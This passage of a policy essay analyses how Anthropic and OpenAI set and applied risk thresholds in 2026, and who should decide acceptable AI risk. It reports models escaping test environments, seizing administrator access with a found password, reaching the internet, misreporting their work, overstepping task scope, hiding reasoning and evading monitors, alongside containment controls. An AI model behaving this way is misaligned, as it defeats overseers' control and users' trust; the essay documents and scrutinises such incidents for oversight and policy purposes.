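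According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, and criteria for the combined risk are often missing or implicit. The standard methods for combining risks are hard to apply to AI. One is to add the risks up with a weight for each, and another is to accept an increase in one risk if there is an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The launch regulators could add their three risks because all concerned casualties, but an AI developer would have to compare deaths with financial losses, manipulation and discrimination, and the weights would be value judgements. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Anyone who regards intolerable risks as absolute would have to reject the model, even if its benefits were large enough for someone who weighs case by case to accept it.

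Adding up the listed risks also omits the ones nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues want developers to include an estimate for these. It would be little more than a guess, but leaving it out amounts to treating the unknown risks as zero.

### The European Code and margins of safety

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires developers to apply risk acceptance criteria that include a safety margin, according to a review by Ziosi and colleagues. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model improving after its assessment; limits of the assessment, such as evaluators failing to draw out the model's full ability; and safeguards that people might get around or switch off. The review found that companies' own thresholds often lack such a margin.

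The Code allows a developer to express a risk either as a probability and a range of damage in euros or as a qualitative score such as "moderate". A developer can therefore meet the requirement to estimate risk without stating a probability that anyone could compare with the limits in aviation or nuclear power. The developer must also explain in a report on the model why it is going ahead.

Choosing the size of the margin also requires a judgement about which error is worse. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger margins where the harm would be greater and harder to reverse. For models whose weights a developer plans to publish, Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold well below the ability of a human expert, perhaps halfway.

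They also describe two ways to compare an uncertain measurement with a threshold. A developer can check whether the average estimate falls below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval does. If a developer had set its limit at a doubling of success, the models in the laboratory trial with novices would have passed on the pooled average, 1.42, and failed on the upper end, 2.62. When the interval spans the limit like this, Raman and colleagues would test more people, and the developer would have to decide whether to hold the model back until the larger trial finished.

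## What developers did in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly restricted, delayed or withheld their most capable models. The same questions apply to each decision: what the company found, which criterion it applied, who decided, what the decision cost or earned, and what an outsider could check.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but didn't release it to the public. Amodei wrote in June that the model had shown that frontier AI poses "very real risks to cybersecurity" that could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. Anthropic gave partners access to the model, which they used to find and close security holes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

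Tests could establish that Mythos Preview was good at finding software flaws, but that skill helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's choice of partners determined which defenders would get a head start, and a security researcher at a small company might have chosen others. The July version of Anthropic's scaling policy still had no threshold for cyber-attacks, so the policy's thresholds don't explain why the company restricted access to the model. The decision seems to have depended on the judgement of the company's leaders.

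Amodei later said in an October post on X, quoted by the technology blog Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up by the time it first filed to go public, at the start of June. Both could be true, since Anthropic might have been worth even more if it had released the model. The restriction may also have advertised how powerful the model was, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

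Partners could test the model's ability on their own software, but they couldn't measure how many attacks the restriction prevented. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access despite the restriction on the day of the announcement.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model.

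This decision followed a published criterion more closely than the year's other major decisions did, because OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies during development as well as before release. OpenAI tightened its controls while it was unsure, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex. But its leadership still had to decide whether 27 days of extra precautions had been enough.

OpenAI first released its Astra model to a limited set of customers, with wider access due within days, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. A short first stage can reveal common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. For example, if serious misuse occurred on average once in 30 days of limited access, a five-day first stage would miss it about 85% of the time.

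OpenAI warned that its extra security checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and accepted that disruption. It also admitted that the model was more likely to disguise its reasoning, though the model couldn't yet do so consistently on complicated problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". At the time, OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Customers could find out which requests the model refused, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI would have released it with the same safeguards if the company had been further ahead.

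### Pauses in August and September

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. One purpose was to make sure staff could monitor the models. Anthropic, whose models had also reached outside systems during tests, stopped some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

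Fortune (2026) described the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic added. OpenAI's new tools would alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and would pause the model automatically if staff couldn't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system to block attempts to escape a test environment and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Starting in April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. The outside experts Fortune consulted welcomed the pauses and controls, though some said more was needed.

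OpenAI restarted its largest training run because it judged the new safeguards good enough. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a model in training exploited a flaw in its network settings and gained limited access to the internet, IT之家 reported. The model reached a public chatbot, which is far less serious than breaking into a company, but the incident showed that containment was weaker than OpenAI had thought.

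OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. To test its containment, it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training system. These changes reduce a risk that OpenAI had underestimated, but they aren't evidence that 11 days was the right length for the pause. OpenAI said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has stopped a training run, although the victim of a break-in can report it.

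### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which came less than a month after its predecessor. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused the week before.

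According to CBS News, Saachi Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and described "a trade off" between staying within the authorised scope of a task and "avoiding laziness" when the model meets an obstacle. Giving up is lazy if there was a permitted way round the obstacle, but pressing on is an overstep if every way round is forbidden.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models each encounter an obstacle in 1,000 tasks. In 800 of those tasks they have a permitted way around it, and in the other 200 the only way around it is forbidden.

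| | Needless stops (of 800) | Oversteps (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 240 | 20 |
| Newer model | 80 | 50 |

The newer model makes 160 fewer needless stops but 30 more oversteps. It is therefore the better model as long as an overstep is less than about 5.3 times as bad as a needless stop. Someone who lets the model tidy a spreadsheet might consider an overstep three times as bad, while someone who lets it run a hospital's network might consider it 100 times as bad, even if both accept every number in the table. As in Karaca's example of the bank, the data can't determine how to weigh the two kinds of error. This weighting could affect how OpenAI trains a model as well as whether it releases one.

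A developer can also look for a model that does better on both counts. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, so the decision didn't waste all the work on it.

Jain said the model missed the bar but didn't specify how many oversteps OpenAI would have tolerated. The model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI may have been comparing the two instead of applying a fixed limit. It is also unclear who made the final decision. OpenAI says only that such decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee.

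OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The release makes it harder to tell what standard a model must meet before OpenAI will release it. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It was also OpenAI's first publicly available model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

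Leaving out an obstacle resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in the new model, and OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring and restricted who could use the most permissive cybersecurity settings. But outsiders can't properly compare the two models, because only one went on sale. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its test results may overstate how well it behaves.

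OpenAI gave up less than two months of sales of an upgrade while continuing to sell GPT-6 Astra. The replacement's token prices were 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the replacement beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. These are the company's own figures, and thezvi found in *AI #197* that the model was less useful in many respects and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. Still, the figures don't suggest that the delay did OpenAI lasting damage.

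Caution was a reason to withhold the model, but a company that cared only about sales might have done the same, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying that the model wouldn't have been good for users.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. The delay was to this training, although some headlines described it as a delayed release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Amodei on two separate decisions about models Anthropic had already trained. Anthropic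 had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models needed. It had also limited employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic delayed pretraining after raising the security and alignment standards it wanted to meet first, not in response to an incident or a credible fear of one. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and building restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't measure how secure the systems now are, because the remaining flaws may matter more than those Anthropic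 fixed.

Anthropic will decide in January whether it has made enough progress, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied. An outsider couldn't predict that decision from his description of the standard. The company's internal standard for the classifiers may be more precise, since engineers can measure how many dangerous requests a classifier misses, but someone still has to choose how many misses are acceptable.

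Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic had also announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers continued to get new products while it held back others. Neither Johnson nor Sambad English names the withheld models.

Tech Trenches makes the critics' main point, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. A company that was going to start training in January anyway could say it had planned to start in November. Anthropic made a related promise that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. Outsiders would have trouble checking this too. Safety research is exempt, so Anthropic has to decide which research qualifies.

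Amodei replied that Anthropic has repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese companies is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies.

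Delaying a release may reduce American developers' lead over Chinese developers less than delaying training would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the real gap might barely change. This argument supports Anthropic's hold on releases, but it gives much less support to delaying pretraining, because that postpones Anthropic's own next model.

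Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a six-week delay set back all future growth at that rate by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be roughly 16% lower than planned, or $2.6 billion lower in a quarter the size of the third. The true loss is probably much smaller, because growth also depends on existing products. Anthropic could afford either loss, as it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

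### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches takes this to be the delay that Amodei announced in November. The details are consistent, though Amodei also gave alignment as a reason.

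The filing is better evidence than the essay that Anthropic changed its plans, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic filed it before November, so it didn't invent the delay afterwards to explain a missed date. But it could have known in October that it wouldn't be ready on time for other reasons.

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that four models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, used it to take administrator control of an outside system and gained access to someone's personal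 data. Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving the internet connection on and said it had found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape oversight.

Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also said it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Anthropic was admitting fairly directly that tests don't settle whether a model is safe enough. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds that Anthropic said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

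These warnings don't show how much safety costs, because companies routinely list everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves if it does. Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages. thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow the frontier alone. Five weeks later, Amodei publicly described the delay as evidence of restraint. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can delay one training run by itself and still refuse to slow down indefinitely. But neither is a neutral estimate of what safety costs, because the filing's readers had money at stake and would like the cost to be low, while people worried about AI may be impressed if it is high.

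### Employees' doubts and Google's releases

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two main concerns: that reinforcement learning can teach a model to win rewards by cheating and getting round restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

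Some of the employees thought the problems could be solved, and others wanted training to stop. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported another option, which was to offer the models only for certain business, scientific and mathematical uses. People who accept the same test results could support any of these options, because they may disagree about how much danger is tolerable or how likely researchers are to find a solution in time.

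Several employees feared that executives would put profit first and thought the executives had become "out of touch with the severity of safety risks", in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back a release even at a cost, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

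The Axios report is valuable because it gives outsiders a view of models they can't test. Its two dozen anonymous sources are enough to establish that serious disagreement exists, but not how common the doubts are, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Anthropic's announcement six days later may not have been a response to its staff, because the prospectus suggests that the company had chosen to delay pretraining before Axios published anything.

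Google continued to release models during these weeks, putting out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said that the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents, and thezvi noted in *AI #196* that users' reactions had been remarkably positive. These releases support Amodei's claim that a developer that waits can lose ground. They don't show that Google was less careful, because its models may have met its own criteria. Checking this would require Google's safety cases.

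### Stated criteria and discretion

None of the developers' published rules fully determined a decision, but some rules did more than others:

| Decision | Relevant published rule | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview restricted | No threshold for cyber-attacks | Whether to restrict it, and who got access |
| GPT-6 Astra's controls and staged release | Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Which safeguards were sufficient |
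| OpenAI's training pauses | Duty to control the risks of Critical models during development | When to stop, what to stop and when to resume |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | No stated limit on oversteps or dishonesty | Where to set the bar |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No rule that fixed a date or a length | The standard, the original date and the new one |
| Anthropic's hold on general release | Commitment to maintain protections against weapons misuse | How good the classifiers must be |

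The training pauses match OpenAI's framework less closely than they appear to in the table. A model that gets out of its test environment suggests that the developer hasn't controlled the risks of development well enough, so stopping is a natural way to apply the rule. But incidents prompted the pauses, not a measurement that crossed a stated limit.

Anthropic had one published threshold that might have applied in November. Its research threshold covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). They attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by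 thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Given that estimate and range, Anthropic could reasonably say either that progress had probably doubled or that nobody had shown it had, depending on which mistake it thought worse. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so other readers can't fully repeat the judgement. Amodei presented the pretraining delay as a voluntary step, not as a consequence of this threshold.

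OpenAI had good reasons to use its discretion and withhold a model that misled users, even without a published limit on how often a model may do so. But when a company relies on discretion, outsiders can't tell whether it would make the same decision next time or, if it releases a model, whether it broke a rule.

### Why outcomes don't reveal motives

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or purely commercial. She expects a careful company to withhold a model like GPT-6.1 Astra 90% of the time. She expects a commercial one to do so 70% of the time, because customers would complain about a dishonest product. If the company withholds the model, she should raise her probability that it is careful from 50% to only about 56%. If she instead expected a careful company to make some expensive sacrifice 60% of the time and a commercial one 10% of the time, seeing the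 sacrifice would raise her probability to about 86%.

A decision that requires a company to give up a lot can be better evidence of its motives than one that requires little, but only if observers know how much it gave up. Anthropic may have given up a lot by restricting Mythos Preview and by its November delay, but most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic itself. A company also gives up less by delaying when it is ahead. In September thezvi argued that Anthropic was in a position to hold back new models because Opus 5.5 was already so strong, which would make a delay easier to choose whatever the reason for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges Anthropic's record to be mixed, with some right decisions made to its own disadvantage and others that circumstances may have forced on it.

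Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the day of the announcement, according to a Financial Times report cited by HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, but this doesn't settle the question either. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or welcomed a lower risk of disaster. Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding Anthropic.

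Tech Trenches relies more on timing, arguing that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to its product launches and fundraising. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those events were frequent. Between 12 September and 30 November, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, published its prospectus, announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and listed its shares. The November essay and the listing were 11 days apart, but a date picked at random from that period had an 86% chance of falling within 11 days of at least one of these events.

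A release also doesn't establish a developer's motive by itself. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money, which gave it a reason to hurry, but a company that didn't need money might also have judged the model safe enough to release. Internal records of what staff recommended and what executives said about sales would be much better evidence of motive. For delays, a developer could give outside evaluators its planned release dates in advance, so that the evaluators could confirm any changes.

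## Who should set the acceptable level of risk

OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, and Anthropic set the one that Anthropic's misuse classifiers hadn't met in November. If either company set its standard too low, many of the people harmed would be strangers who had no part in the decision. Technical expertise, like Bethe's before the first atomic test, doesn't settle how much danger other people should have to live with. Instead of each developer choosing its own standard, several developers could run a body that sets one, or a public authority could set it.

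### Leaving it to the developer

A developer's staff have watched the model train, can test versions that outsiders never see, and know which safeguards they trust least. They also learn from how people use the model. Dean Ball, who contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody can work out good safeguards by thought alone. He disagreed with some of the restrictions Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5, but thought it was wise to start cautiously, because large-scale use would probably have shown the company how to make the model more useful without making it less safe.

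Developers can also act faster than legislatures. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warned that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing the previous model.

Letting several developers decide separately whether to release their models is better than leaving the decision to a single regulator when needless delay is the main worry, but worse when one release could cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers have equivalent models, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging its own. If the models are safe, the public goes without only when all five developers wrongly withhold them, which happens once in 100,000 cases. A regulator with the same error rate would wrongly withhold them one time in ten. If the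 models are dangerous, one mistaken release is enough to expose everybody, and the chance of at least one is about 41%, compared with 10% for the regulator. Real developers use similar tests and probably make similar mistakes, which would narrow both gaps.

Competition might raise standards. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company adopts a safety practice, recruits say they joined because of it, and rivals copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says this almost always works once a few have done it. Amodei is describing a company he runs, and thezvi worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to show they would fit in. Amodei also concedes that the approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

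The usual objection to letting developers set the acceptable level of risk is that they have a conflict of interest. According to Ball, they recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay costs them money immediately. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Courts can make a careless company pay for harm, but the company can't lose more than it is worth.

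For example, a model might have a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a delay costing $500 million would eliminate that risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society should want the delay. A developer worth $100 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If it followed its financial interest, it would release the model, even with an honest estimate of the risk. A company worth $1 trillion would have more reason to wait, though the worst disasters could cost even more than that.

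Amodei wants to keep this liability, and he doesn't want compliance with a safety law to protect a company from lawsuits. But he doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and writes that nobody should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

### A body that developers run together

In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

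A shared standard could help with the problem Anthropic cited when it gave up its commitment to pause. A company that delays a model has less reason to fear losing customers to a rival if the rival has to follow the same rule. The body's staff could understand the tests as well as the developers do and revise the standard within weeks. Developers might also report embarrassing incidents more readily to such a body than to an official who could prosecute them.

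The voting rule would partly determine how strict the standard is. Suppose three companies would release a model if the probability that it is dangerous were below 1%, 4% and 10% respectively. If they need unanimity, the third company can block anything stricter than 10%. If a majority is enough, they will probably settle on 4%, because the second and third companies prefer it to 1%, and the first and second prefer it to 10%. The third company would then have to delay models it wanted to sell, and it might leave unless there were a penalty for leaving.

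The planned authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. FINRA can fine its members and bar people from the industry. A body that the developers set up alone couldn't compel a competitor to join. According to Stan, the three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The reports don't specify what enforcement powers the planned authority would have.

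Even if companies set the acceptable level of risk by majority vote, the result would reflect only the preferences of companies that all make money from releases. The public might prefer a risk level of 0.1%, but none of the companies voting would have a commercial reason to propose it.

The founders could also use the standard to protect themselves from competition. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) makes this complaint about Amodei's plan for coordinated limits, and the complaint applies at least as well to a private body. Large companies can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would equal 20% of revenue for a start-up with annual sales of $100 million, but only about 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

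A rule that applies only to developers near the frontier would spare most start-ups this cost, but it wouldn't prevent the founders from choosing tests that suit their own products. For instance, a standard that relied heavily on monitoring customers' requests would rule out publishing a model's weights, whatever the model could do. That might be the right rule for a dangerous model, but a company that sells monitored access would gain from it whether or not the model was dangerous.

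### The people exposed to the risk

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the tolerable level of risk, including how much harm to human life is acceptable, should be decided through democratic deliberation, not by companies or independent AI safety organisations. They say that governments have not agreed on an answer for AI, and that "AI technologists" have set their own limits instead. In their view, a supposed arms race with China and speculation about human extinction have distorted those limits.

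Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the study of risk, distinguished measuring a risk from deciding how much of it a society will bear. He thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with the measurement, and that a government that lets technical experts make the decision shows signs of autocracy. Starr's division of labour resembles Jeffrey's, but Starr based his on who is entitled to decide, whereas Jeffrey was mainly concerned with the different uses that people make of one hypothesis.

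Starr also thought that societies count harm in different ways. A purely proportional system treats one person disabled for a year as equal to 365 people disabled for a day each. In what he called an individual value system, each further day that the same person suffers counts for more than the last. If the first day counts as 1, the second as 2 and so on, the single person's year counts as 66,795, while the 365 separate days still count as 365. Starr associated the proportional approach with autocracies and military organisations, and said that democracies use a mixture. An evaluator who reports only expected total harm has adopted the proportional system, perhaps without realising it.

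Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of using the terms of safety engineering without its rigor. In aviation or nuclear power, a "safety case" must show that a system meets a limit society has accepted. An AI developer can use the same term for an argument that its model meets a limit the developer invented, which makes the argument sound more authoritative than it is.

The history supports them less than they suggest. One established threshold they cite is Starr's own recommendation that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about one in 10,000. Starr was an engineer, and he based this figure on the risks that people already accept in everyday life. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, which involves little deliberation. Still, a legislature could have rejected Starr's figure,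 and voters could have removed the legislators, whereas voters have no such control over Anthropic's definition of CB-2.

An old limit may also fit a new technology badly. Only people near a nuclear plant face the highest risk from it, whereas an engineered epidemic could reach anyone. If 300 million people each had a one in 10,000 chance of dying from such a risk each year, about 30,000 would die per year on average. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's demand for public deliberation about AI, but counts against their hope that limits from the nuclear age can be applied to AI unchanged.

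The argument doesn't depend on their dismissal of existential risk as speculative. People who think AI could kill everyone have, if anything, more reason to want a say in how much of that risk developers take. The harder problem is that most of the people exposed can't vote in the country where the developer is based. An American statute could be thoroughly democratic at home and still impose a risk on people in Kenya or Brazil. Stan notes that 21 countries and the European Union called in September 2026 for international oversight of frontier AI.

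### Amodei's proposed power to block models

Khlaaf and Myers West would take this decision away from companies such as Anthropic. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also wants government to be able to overrule developers. In June 2026 he proposed mandatory testing by specialist organisations, either public bodies or private ones that the state approves and inspects. According to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), a government could block or reverse the deployment of a model if it found the risks unacceptable. The power would cover only four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Amodei also asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

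His November essay goes further by applying the power to training as well as release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed third parties test models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
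- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds stop training or deployment when safety and security haven't kept pace.

The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

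Amodei's reasons differ from those of Khlaaf and Myers West. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and he wants laws partly because some developers may be careless. If every developer were careful and competent, much of his case for a power to block would no longer apply, but Khlaaf and Myers West's still would, because a careful company would still be deciding how much danger other people must accept.

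Amodei also disagrees with Khlaaf and Myers West about China. He opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Khlaaf and Myers West regard that argument as a pretext for lowering safety standards, and think that letting technologists decide in the name of democracy makes a country less democratic.

A bill before Congress, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. If Congress passed it after proper deliberation, Khlaaf and Myers West would have grounds to accept it as a legitimate decision about risk, whether or not they agreed with it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a halt "infeasible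 and undesirable". He would let government reject particular models, but he has his own answer to whether society should accept the risks of continuing at all.

His proposal also leaves the acceptable level of risk open. It lists the dangers and specifies who could stop a model, but somebody would have to decide how likely a danger must be to justify a block. thezvi similarly asks who would decide what the risk assessments must contain and whether they are good enough.

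Some critics doubt that any regulator could make this judgement well. Common Dreams quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who say that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. They fear that companies would keep taking the same risks "but now with a stamp of approval". But if nobody can reliably determine these dangers, developers can't either, so the argument favours stopping development over leaving the decision with companies.

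Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a law to put it into practice. He says the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft written by the industry. The draft would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block a model unless the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock says Anthropic seems to regard its support for the draft as a mistake, but he doesn't find that explanation plausible.

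The draft is better evidence than an essay of what Anthropic wanted in October, because lobbying can change the law that binds the company. But the draft doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere in November, since companies change their positions. Bullock suggests a fair test, which is to write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

### The restrictions of June 2026

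Shortly after Amodei published his June proposal, the Trump administration ordered his company, Anthropic, to limit access to Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first order of its kind to an AI company. Ball wrote that the administration had revoked public access because of security fears. He added that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

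An executive order from earlier that month had described the government's testing programme as voluntary. Ball argued that the programme worked in practice as a licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew which safeguards a company needed to get a licence. In that situation, he expected officials to refuse every request to release a model as capable as Mythos.

His prediction fits the earlier example of the official who never approves a risky release because people blame her only for disasters. A published standard would give her something to cite when she approves one. It would also let companies design their systems to meet it, and let outsiders check whether the government had treated two companies alike.

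Ball considered the officials badly equipped to write one. He reported that senior officials had dismissed a newly hired head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, within days. Its staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work for much of the crisis. Ball also feared that restricting the best models to a few approved organisations would concentrate power in groups that were already powerful, including the government.

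His essay opens by saying that it doesn't represent any view of OpenAI, one of the two companies affected, so readers may reasonably want more evidence than his word about what officials knew. But he called the administration's security concerns legitimate and wanted clear, predictable regulation rather than freedom for developers to release whatever they liked. The refusals also didn't last indefinitely, since OpenAI began releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September.

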